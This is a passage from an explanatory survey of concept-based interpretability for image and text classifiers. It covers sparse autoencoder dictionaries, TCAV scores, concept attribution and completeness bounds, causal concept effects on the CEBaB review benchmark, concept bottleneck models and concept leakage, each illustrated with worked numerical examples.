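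Geometry also limits which concepts features can isolate. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature with a flat boundary can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. A combination of features that must all be active can isolate a concept surrounded by others, since each feature can cut off one side. But such a combination cannot isolate the surrounding examples while excluding those in the middle. For example, if cats lie in the middle of the other animals, it cannot isolate "animals other than cats".

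Fel and colleagues tested how well features match known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some feature was active exactly when a given object was present. For DINOv2, accuracy was 81% with top-k autoencoders and 94% with relaxed archetypal ones. With 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the top-k result is poor. The archetypal result is much better, but Fel and colleagues set the dictionary size to the exact number of objects, which a user would not know.

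They also checked whether the dictionaries contained the directions that a classifier's last layer uses to recognise its classes. For ResNet50, with 32,000 dictionary vectors, the average cosine similarity between a class direction and the closest dictionary vector was 0.31 for the top-k autoencoder and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. Part of the mismatch may arise because a class direction detects a class, while a dictionary vector adds it to the activations, but a user searching the top-k dictionary would rarely find a close match.

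In another test, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features for 113 yes-or-no tasks, using 4 to 128 labelled texts. Their features often did better than sparse autoencoder features, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test compares only these two kinds of features, so it does not show whether classifiers trained on either kind do better than classifiers trained on the original activations.

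These results give no reason to prefer a sparse autoencoder for a concept one can already name and label. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which is cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

### Two literatures with one method

Researchers in concept-based explanation for vision and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, arrived at dictionaries by different routes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, vision and language researchers long worked in separate communities, sometimes with similar techniques, and sparse autoencoders build on decades of work on sparse coding.

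The two literatures still tend to test different things. In the vision papers on ACE and ICE, people named concepts or matched them to pictures. In the work on language models, another language model often writes the names, and automatic scores replace human judgement. Researchers can use these scores to check thousands of features, but the scores do not show that a person would understand a feature or find it useful.

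Mechanistic studies look more closely at how a network computes its output. Some trace circuits, which are chains of components that together perform a task, such as predicting the name that should follow "Mary gave a drink to". CRAFT's search for sub-concepts in an earlier layer comes close to tracing a circuit, but it does not show that the network builds the later concept from those sub-concepts.

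Vision researchers usually intervene on concepts by deleting them and measuring how far a classifier's accuracy falls, while researchers on generative models intervene to change a particular behaviour. Stępień and colleagues cite Cassano and colleagues (2026), who found that sparse autoencoders were good at locating concepts in image generators, but that directly removing the features produced visible faults in the pictures.

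## Measuring how much a concept contributes to an output

A concept embedding can show that a layer encodes a concept, but not that g, the second half of the network, uses it. To measure a concept's contribution, one has to intervene and measure how the output changes. Some concept attribution methods shift the activations slightly, some remove the concept from them, and others change the concept in the input.

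### The TCAV score

TCAV measures the response to a very small change. Kim and colleagues take a picture x of a class and a concept activation vector v, scaled to length 1, and calculate

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v.

Here g(h(x)) is the class score before it is converted into a probability, and the gradient ∇g lists how fast that score rises with each activation. If the gradient is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S(x) is 2.0, so a step of 0.01 along v raises the score by about 0.02. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures.

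Since even a random set of pictures produces a vector, Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They typically fit the vector 500 times, using the same concept pictures but new random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless vector. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras and left "striped" as the most important concept.

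Passing the test shows that the effect is consistent, not that it is large. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, even an average of 0.53 passes. The test also can't reveal a flaw in the concept pictures, such as grass behind every horse, because every run uses them.

The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. If the sensitivities S(x) for five pictures are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −5, the score is 0.8 because four of the five are positive. This suggests that the concept supports the class. But the mean is −0.99, because the concept has almost no effect in four pictures and a large negative effect in the fifth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score uses only the sign, and mention that a different measure could include magnitude.

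The TCAV score is even less informative in a network's last hidden layer. There, g is usually a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture, and a single concept vector scores either 0 or 1.

The effect of a small step may also be a poor measure of the concept's total effect. If a picture already shows so many stripes that the zebra score has levelled off, the sensitivity is close to zero even though removing the stripes would lower the score a lot. Yeh and colleagues describe a variant that deals with this by adding up the sensitivities along a path from activations without the concept to the actual activations.

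Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew how much the picture mattered. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the picture itself. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the training captions became less reliable. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture by both measures.

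A TCAV score can also point to the cause of an error. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

### Removing a concept from the activations

With the encoder and decoder of a concept discovery method, one can remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero and running the rebuilt activations through g. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways of calculating a concept's contribution:

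- Occlusion removes the concept while keeping the others, and records how far the score falls.
- Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero, adds the one concept and records how far the score rises.
- Gradient times input multiplies the coefficient by the rate at which the score changes with it.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and g gives them the weights 2 and 1 and adds a bias of 0.5. For one photograph the activations are (3, 2.5), so the network's score for "parrot" is 6 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 9. The concept vectors are (1, 0) for "hooked beak" and (1, 1) for "green feathers", and the encoder returns the coefficients 1 and 2. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

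1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2),

which give a score of 8.5. (Coefficients of 0.5 and 2.5 would have rebuilt them exactly, so the encoder in this example is imperfect.)

One unit of "hooked beak" adds 2 to the score, and one unit of "green feathers" adds 2 + 1 = 3. The contributions are therefore 2 for the beak and 6 for the feathers, and adding the bias gives a score of 8.5. All three calculations agree here. For example, removing the beak leaves the activations (2, 2) and a score of 6.5, which is 2 less than before.

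CRAFT, the discovery method of Fel and colleagues, instead uses Sobol indices, a statistical tool for analysing complicated models. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, repeats this many times and records how much the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, after fixing the random numbers for all the other concepts. When g and the decoder are linear, each index is the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. In the example, the index is 4/40 = 0.1 for the beak and 36/40 = 0.9 for the feathers. The index would be the same if the feathers contributed −6, so it measures how much a concept matters but not whether it raises or lowers the class score.

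### From reconstruction error to completeness

The contributions in the example add up to 8.5, but the network's score is 9. In 2026, Kůr and colleagues derived a limit on this kind of gap in terms of L, the Lipschitz constant of g. For any two sets of activations, the outputs of g differ by at most L times the distance between the activations.

Apply this to the original and the rebuilt activations of a single picture. The difference between the two outputs is at most L times the reconstruction gap. Squaring both sides, averaging over many pictures and taking the square root preserves the inequality, so

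fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Both errors are root mean squares. The reconstruction error compares the activations with their rebuilt versions, and the fidelity error compares the corresponding outputs.

The completeness error is the lowest error that any function could achieve when predicting the network's output from the concept coefficients. The decoder followed by g is one such function, and the best function cannot do worse. Hence

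completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

For a single weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector, here √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. The reconstruction gap for the photograph is 0.5, so the limit on the gap in the score is about 2.24 × 0.5 = 1.12. The actual gap in the score is only 0.5 because the reconstruction is wrong only in the second activation, which has the smaller weight. An error of the same length would reach the limit if it were along (2, 1) and would not change the score if it were along (1, −2).

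With one picture, the completeness error is zero, since some function maps the coefficients 1 and 2 to 9. If we add a second picture with activations (3, 1.5) and a score of 8, and the encoder returns the same coefficients for it, no function can return both scores. The best function returns 8.5 for both pictures, so the completeness error is 0.5.

Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, this error measures agreement with the network's own outputs. The definition allows any function of the coefficients, however complicated, so a low completeness error shows only that the coefficients contain enough information to approximate those outputs. It doesn't show that the network combines the concepts in a way a person could follow.

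To see how close the errors come to these limits, Kůr and colleagues tested five discovery methods on ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which g is not very sensitive. Replacing the decoder and g with other fitted functions reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the fidelity error was usually a good estimate of the completeness error, which can't be computed directly because nobody can search through all possible functions.

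### When the head is not linear

If both g and the decoder are linear apart from constants, the contributions add up to the reconstructed score under all three calculations. This condition holds for many explanations of a class score from the last hidden layer, but not for explanations of class probabilities, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is not linear.

Suppose instead that a later unit responds only to the part of the combined evidence above 2. With coefficients u₁ for the beak and u₂ for the feathers, its output is

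max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 2).

For the coefficients 1 and 2, the output is 1, but the three calculations disagree.

| Calculation | Beak | Feathers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Neither concept alone activates the unit, so insertion assigns each a contribution of zero. Removing either one switches the unit off, so occlusion assigns each the whole output. The gradient does not depend on the threshold because the unit is already active.

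Kůr and colleagues extend their guarantee to curved functions by adding a term that depends on how fast the gradient changes and how large the coefficients are. In practice, the resulting limit on the error is far too loose to be useful. With 50 concepts, a nonlinear decoder and activations taken just before the final layer, the limit was 1,726 and the actual error was roughly 4 to 7, depending on the calculation. The decoder also used ReLU units, whose gradient jumps when they switch on, so the gradient's rate of change may have no finite maximum. The theorem requires one, and the researchers estimated it from samples.

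ConceptSHAP divides the credit among concepts so that their shares always sum to the total. Yeh and colleagues base it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It averages what each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added. In the unit with the threshold, the beak adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. The feathers also get 0.5, and the two shares sum to the correct output of 1.

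ConceptSHAP itself divides the completeness score of a set of concepts instead of the output for one picture. For m concepts, the score of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and η is the completeness score. The factor before the difference is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i.

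If a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, neither concept is useful without the other, and each gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5. Two copies of one sufficient concept also get 0.5 each, although removing either copy loses nothing. The score therefore does not distinguish concepts that are useful only together from concepts that can replace each other. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, since ten concepts have 1,024 subsets and measuring the completeness of a subset normally means fitting a new small network.

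### From a concept back to the pixels

A contribution of 6 for "green feathers" does not show which part of the photograph it came from. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues used in their woodpecker example, gives both the contribution and its location. The method passes the class score backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs, roughly in proportion to how much each input contributed to the unit's activation. At a chosen layer, the method keeps the amount that reached one channel, sets the others to zero and continues backwards to the pixels.

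If a class score of 8 divides into 2 for a beak channel and 6 for a feather channel, the values in the beak heatmap sum to 2 and those in the feather heatmap sum to 6. Adding the two maps gives the ordinary heatmap for the class, which mixes both concepts. The totals match exactly only if none of the score is lost, for example to the units' biases. Dividing the score proportionally is a convention, and other rules would divide it differently.

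### Why sums that add up are not yet causes

Different sets of concept vectors can divide the same score differently, so contributions that add up exactly do not show which division is right. In the parrot example, the contributions of 2 and 6 add up to the reconstructed score. Suppose another discovery method returned (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its concept vectors. With coefficients of 3 and 2, they rebuild the same activations, (3, 2), and their contributions of 6 and 2 add up to the same score. The vector (1, 0) is in both dictionaries, but it contributes 2 in the first and 6 in the second.

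Removing a coefficient also isn't the same as removing the concept from the photograph. Editing the beak out of a photograph of a parrot might also change the coefficients for several other concepts, because h computes all of them from the same pixels. The activations left after removing only one coefficient may not correspond to any possible picture.

Causal concept effects avoid these problems by changing the concept in the input. Yeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that outputs 1 for white animals and 0 for black ones. Suppose the dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The average output is then 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. A concept vector for "cat" may point towards "white", so TCAV could score "cat" as important. But turning every cat into a dog of the same colour would leave all the outputs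 unchanged.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept c as

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)],

where E stands for the average. The term "do" means that someone sets the concept to that value, instead of selecting pictures that happen to have it. In the example, selecting cats and dogs gives a difference of 0.8, while the causal effect is 0.

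Making the changed pictures is difficult. When Goyal and colleagues could not control the concept directly, they trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input. One version creates new pictures with and without the concept, and another starts from the encoding of an existing picture. They caution that the generator may not reproduce how real images arise, and that their method probably reduces confounding without removing it. For example, a generator trained on mostly white cats might change the colour along with the animal.

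### A comparison on restaurant reviews

Text is easier for people to edit than photographs, so *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used edited restaurant reviews to build a benchmark with known concept effects. Starting from 2,299 reviews, paid editors changed the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise and kept everything else the same. One simplified example praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. An editor might rewrite it to say the lobster was terrible, or remove any mention of the lobster. The full set has 15,089 texts. Five people judged each text's opinion of the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

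The effect of a concept on a model is then the difference between the model's outputs for two versions of a review. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model, by an average of 1.90 stars, and raised people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98, so the model apparently gave service more weight than people did. An explanation of the model should show how concepts affect the model's ratings, even where those effects differ from the effects on people's ratings.

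The researchers tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited text. Their adapted versions of TCAV and ConceptSHAP return a number for each possible rating. The other methods work as follows:

- Matching finds another real review with the opinions that the edited review should have, and subtracts one model output from the other.
- Difference of averages compares the outputs for all reviews that have different opinions of the aspect.
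- S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the output from all four opinions, then changes one of them.
- INLP repeatedly fits linear classifiers for the concept and deletes from the activations the directions they use.
- CausaLM trains a second language model whose activations are meant to contain no information about the concept.

The table shows the average errors for BERT. The overall error is the distance between the predicted and the actual change in the output. The direction error is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is about 1 for a random guess. The size error compares only the lengths of the two changes.

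| Method | Overall error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Difference of averages | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

No method was best on every measure, but matching, included as a simple baseline, did better than most of the specialised methods. INLP had the lowest direction error for BERT, slightly below that of matching, but its direction error for GPT-2, another language model, was 1.00. A ranking from one model therefore may not hold for another.

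TCAV predicted the direction no better than chance, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Matching and S-Learner are told which opinion is changing and in which direction, while TCAV gives a review the same score whether its opinion of the service becomes better or worse. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of change, TCAV's correct predictions for one kind cancel its wrong predictions for the other, and the average direction error is close to 1 even for a good concept vector. In the caption experiment, TCAV only had to show which of two concepts mattered more. The CEBaB results are still a good reason not to read a TCAV score as the amount by which an output would change.

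The true effects in the benchmark are somewhat noisy. For 176 edits, two people rewrote the same review with the same goal, and the ratings of the two versions usually differed by at most one star. The benchmark also covers only one task, in which the concepts are opinions that contribute very directly to the overall opinion.

Later methods learn directly from edited reviews. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second model to imitate the first on both original and edited reviews. In one version, the second model receives the original review and a marker such as "service becomes positive", and must produce the first model's output for the edited review. In the other, they reserve some of the second model's activations for each concept. During training, they replace these activations with those from a review that has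 the desired opinion, which forces the model to store the concept there.

Wu and colleagues report the best results on CEBaB up to that time, but one of their two training methods used 19,684 pairs of original and edited reviews, while the methods in the original comparison had not used the benchmark's edited training reviews. Their other training method used pairs of existing reviews with matching opinions, which is more realistic for datasets without edits but still requires a label for every concept. The second model predicted ratings about as well as the first, so Wu and colleagues suggest using it as a replacement. Its explanations would then describe the model in use. They describe the first model only to the extent that the second imitates it accurately.

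## Networks trained to predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its output only from the concepts it predicts. Researchers were building such models to recognise faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea with modern networks, and most later designs are attempts to fix a weakness in theirs.

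### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Papers on these models usually write

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ),

where g is now the first half of the network and f the second. The function g turns the picture x into a list of k predicted concepts ĉ, and f turns that list into the output ŷ. To convert an existing design, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units, one for each concept. Every training example needs the true concepts c as well as the correct output y, but the finished model needs only the picture.

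There are three ways to train the two halves:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from pictures and f to predict the output from the true concepts. The halves meet only after training.
- Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's typical mistakes.
- Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts.

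With λ = 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. As λ grows, training gives priority to predicting the concepts, and the result approaches that of sequential training.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the bird photographs in the CUB dataset. The X-ray models first predicted ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird models predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes and then the species.

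| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Error in X-ray concepts | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

The X-ray errors are root mean squares. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, two of the schemes misclassified about six or seven more pictures per hundred than the ordinary network did, and joint training removed most of that difference. The researchers also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task, without using them to compute its output. It had the lowest error on birds (16.2%), so concept labels can improve accuracy without a bottleneck. But changing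 that network's predicted concepts does not affect its output.

The low attribute error for birds is weak evidence that the model detects the attributes in each picture. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled "black wing", every crow received that label, even in pictures that hide the wing. A model can therefore predict the attribute by recognising the crow. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which bottleneck models went on predicting a concept after researchers covered the part of the picture that contained it.

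Concepts can make a model less dependent on backgrounds. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models in between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute such as "black wing", so during training each attribute appeared against many backgrounds, while each species appeared against only one kind. The researchers do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help in this way.

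### Correcting the concepts

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a value the user supplies and recomputes the output. Suppose f calculates the severity of arthritis as

0.5 + 1.2 × (bone spur) + 0.8 × (narrow joint space),

and g outputs 0.9 for the spur and 0.5 for the joint space. The predicted severity is 1.98. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image, she can set its value to 0, and the prediction falls to 0.9. This shows how the model depends on its own concept values. It does not show what removing a bone spur would do to a patient.

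Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from the dataset instead of asking radiologists or birdwatchers. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its f was trained on true concept values. In the other models, f was trained on predicted values, which are distributed differently.

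One joint model for X-rays got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. They had trained it with λ set to 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight, so its units matched them less closely. Accurate outputs and concepts also do not guarantee useful interventions. When the researchers replaced a small neural network with a linear f, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same but corrections became less effective, and they could not explain why.

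Corrections were harder to define for birds. In the sequential and joint models, f takes as input each concept's logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid function converts into a probability. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the logit with the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present, and with the 5th percentile if it was absent. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and only where that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, though usually only after several groups of corrections. The researchers call these results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species have the same attributes. Each correction also came from a list of the true species' attributes, so a long series of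 corrections came close to identifying the species.

*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets users make corrections in ordinary language. A bottleneck model predicts the concepts and a shortlist of species, and a language model chooses from the shortlist using the names of the concepts. In one example, the language model mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet. It changed its answer after the user wrote that the bird had a forward-arching feather on its head, a feature that was not among the bottleneck model's concepts. However, this method replaces the simple f with a large language model, whose written reasoning may not describe how it reached the answer.

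### Giving each concept more room

A single number can record whether a wing is black but not how the black is distributed. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, give each concept a vector instead. For each picture, the network computes one vector v⁺ for "present", another v⁻ for "absent" and a probability p, and passes

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

to the final predictor. A user intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0.

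He and colleagues report that such a model identified 79.9% of CUB birds correctly, against 75.2% for a standard bottleneck and 82.5% for a network without one. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) found no such advantage in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, where the same kind of model and a standard bottleneck both scored about 77.5% on CUB. Their comparison used fewer than half of the attribute groups, and the standard bottleneck already matched the ordinary network, so the vectors had no lost accuracy to recover.

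Concept whitening, introduced by Chen, Bei and Rudin in 2020, reorganises a layer without narrowing it. It replaces a normalisation layer, usually in a network that has already been trained, with the transformation

z = QᵀW(h − m).

Here h is the layer's activations and m is their average. The matrix W whitens the activations by rescaling and mixing them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q then rotates the space so that pictures of each concept score high on that concept's axis. Further training adapts the rest of the network.

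The network still uses the remaining axes, which have no assigned concept, so its output does not have to depend on the named ones. The method also works poorly for concepts that often occur together, such as hooked beaks and green feathers, because whitening requires their axes to be uncorrelated across the data.

### Making a bottleneck from a trained network

The post-hoc bottlenecks described earlier turn concept embeddings into a classifier by training a new linear predictor on the concept scores. For activations (3, 2), a "hooked beak" vector of (1, 0) gives a score of 3, and a "green feathers" vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4. If the concepts leave out something the task needs, the builder can add a second predictor that takes the original activations as input. This recovers accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of the output.

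Label-free bottlenecks, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, need pictures labelled with their classes but not with concepts. A language model lists properties that might distinguish the classes, given their names. CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture, then scores every training picture for every property, and a new layer on top of the existing network learns to reproduce those scores.

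A list of concepts written from class names may include properties that can't be seen in a picture. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" on a list for photographs of skin lesions. Their method starts from what the network has already learned. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and show the language model GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate each feature and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 names the feature, then labels that concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures. They train a new concept layer on these labels.

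The researchers train each new unit on fresh labels instead of using the autoencoder's coefficients directly, because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about what a feature represents. This training ties the unit to the name, so the unit may differ from the feature that inspired it. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

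A dictionary of thousands of features is still too long for anyone to inspect. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects only the features that a task needs. It first trains an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", on the same activations, and then builds the bottleneck one concept at a time. Each round takes the pictures on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's and finds the patches that affect the teacher's output but not the bottleneck's. It then adds the feature active in those patches that best explains the remaining difference. On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, round 11 added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped identify chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped identify golf balls.

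During the final training, the researchers repeatedly cut the list off after a random number of concepts, so the classifier learns to work with only the first few. It can then stop as soon as it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. On five of six image datasets, the bottleneck used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full dictionary. The exception was the skin lesion dataset, where reaching even 90% of the model's own full accuracy took 135 concepts. The researchers point out that the method also copies the teacher's shortcuts, though a short list of concepts makes them easier to notice.

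### Concepts written as text

A language model can't derive concepts from class names if nobody knows the classes. In *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a model that handles both images and text describes unlabelled pictures, and CLIP scores each description by how much better it fits its own picture than the other pictures in a batch. "A bird on a branch" fits many pictures and scores low, while a precise description of a bird's markings scores higher. The researchers train the model to prefer its higher-scoring descriptions and repeat the process ten times.

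They then extract a bank of concepts from the descriptions, represent each picture by its CLIP similarity to each concept in the bank, and train a linear classifier on these similarities. The classifier identified 85.1% of CUB birds correctly, compared with 74.8% when the concepts came from the same model before the training. Across eight datasets, the method beat the best of four earlier methods by 7.4 percentage points on average.

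The concepts also exposed a shortcut in skin photographs, where coloured calibration patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Removing the training pictures flagged by the concepts and retraining the classifier lowered the error rate these patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. This is still high, but the model that proposed the concepts was trained only on unlabelled pictures of plants and animals.

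*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept layer with written captions. An image-and-text model writes five descriptions of each picture, a program deletes the names of classes and related groups, and a text classifier predicts the class from these captions alone. The classifier identified 76.9% of CUB birds correctly. On Flowers-102, a set of 102 kinds of flower, it reached 84.2%, well below the 94% to 99% published for several other bottlenecks. This may be because captions describe petal shape poorly.

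### Comparing a picture with learned examples

Prototype networks explain a prediction by comparing the picture with examples. The best known, ProtoPNet (2019), learns vectors called prototypes that stand for pieces of training pictures, such as a particular woodpecker's striped head. It measures how closely each patch of a new picture resembles each prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and adds these up with learned weights. An explanation shows the matching pieces side by side. The network needs no concept labels, but the user has to work out what the two pieces have in common, which may be colour, shape or lighting.

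Some later models combine prototypes with concept vectors. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives each unlabelled concept its own prototype. The more closely a picture's vector for a concept matches the prototype, the more likely the concept is to be active. The class score is a weighted sum of the active concepts. For a photograph of a dark-eyed junco, the model used concepts that the researchers described as "eyes/beak", "wings" and "trunk/tree". A neural network computes new weights from the concept vectors for every picture, so "wings" can count for a species in one picture and against it in the next. A user therefore can't infer a general rule from a single explanation.

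### How information leaks through a concept

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose two bird species both have black wings, and a bottleneck model's "black wing" unit outputs about 0.6 for species A and 0.9 for species B. Anything above 0.5 counts as "present", so a user correctly concludes that both species have black wings. But f can still separate the species with a threshold of 0.75. The extra information in the score may come from the beak, the bird's size or the background.

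A concept score can reasonably vary, since a score of 0.6 for "black wing" may reflect uncertainty about a wing that is half hidden. The variation is a problem when it depends on something other than the wing that helps to predict the class. The explanation then lists "black wing", although the model distinguished the species by their beaks.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the usual training objective, which rewards a unit for containing all the information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing more. They say there is no bottleneck, because in the worst case a unit could encode the entire picture and still predict its concept perfectly. The logits in Koh and colleagues' bird models show how a single number can carry extra information. Logits of 5 and 9 both mean "present" with a probability above 99%, so the concept error is tiny for both, but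 f takes the logits themselves as input and can easily distinguish them.

Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. For example, the "black wing" unit might output 0.4 for a bird of species A. A user sees that the wing is black and sets the score to 1. Since f has learned to associate scores above 0.75 with species B, this correction makes it predict the wrong species. Setting the score to the unit's 95th percentile instead carries the same risk, because the highest scores belong mostly to species B.

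### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues propose a repair that adds a term to the training objective. If a unit's value z contains only information about its concept, z should be predictable from the concept's true label c. Training therefore penalises the squared distance between z and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It also adds random noise to z to hide small differences.

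On the logit scale, the scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are about 0.4 and 2.2. Their squared distances from 3 are about 6.8 and 0.6, so the penalty pulls both values towards 3, and pulls the value for species A more strongly. A factor γ sets the weight of the penalty.

To measure leakage, the researchers chose properties of the pictures that were not among the concepts, such as the colour of the floor in a computer-generated room. They trained one classifier to predict the property from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the model's concept layer. Leakage is the reduction in uncertainty that the concept layer brings, as a share of the total uncertainty about the property:

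leakage = [H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N).

H stands for uncertainty, N for the property, C for the true concepts and Z for the concept layer. The table compares a standard bottleneck with the repaired version at the highest γ.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, repaired | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
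| Shapes3D (shapes in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape, but none of the concepts described it. A model that used only the concepts should have done badly, yet the standard bottleneck was almost always right. Its concept layer must have encoded the shape in outputs labelled as other concepts. Concept accuracy was 100% in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem.

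The repair stopped this on the two artificial datasets but made little difference on real photographs. For birds, the reduction from 3.8% to 2.4% is not much larger than the variation between runs. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the extra information from varied pictures is still difficult.

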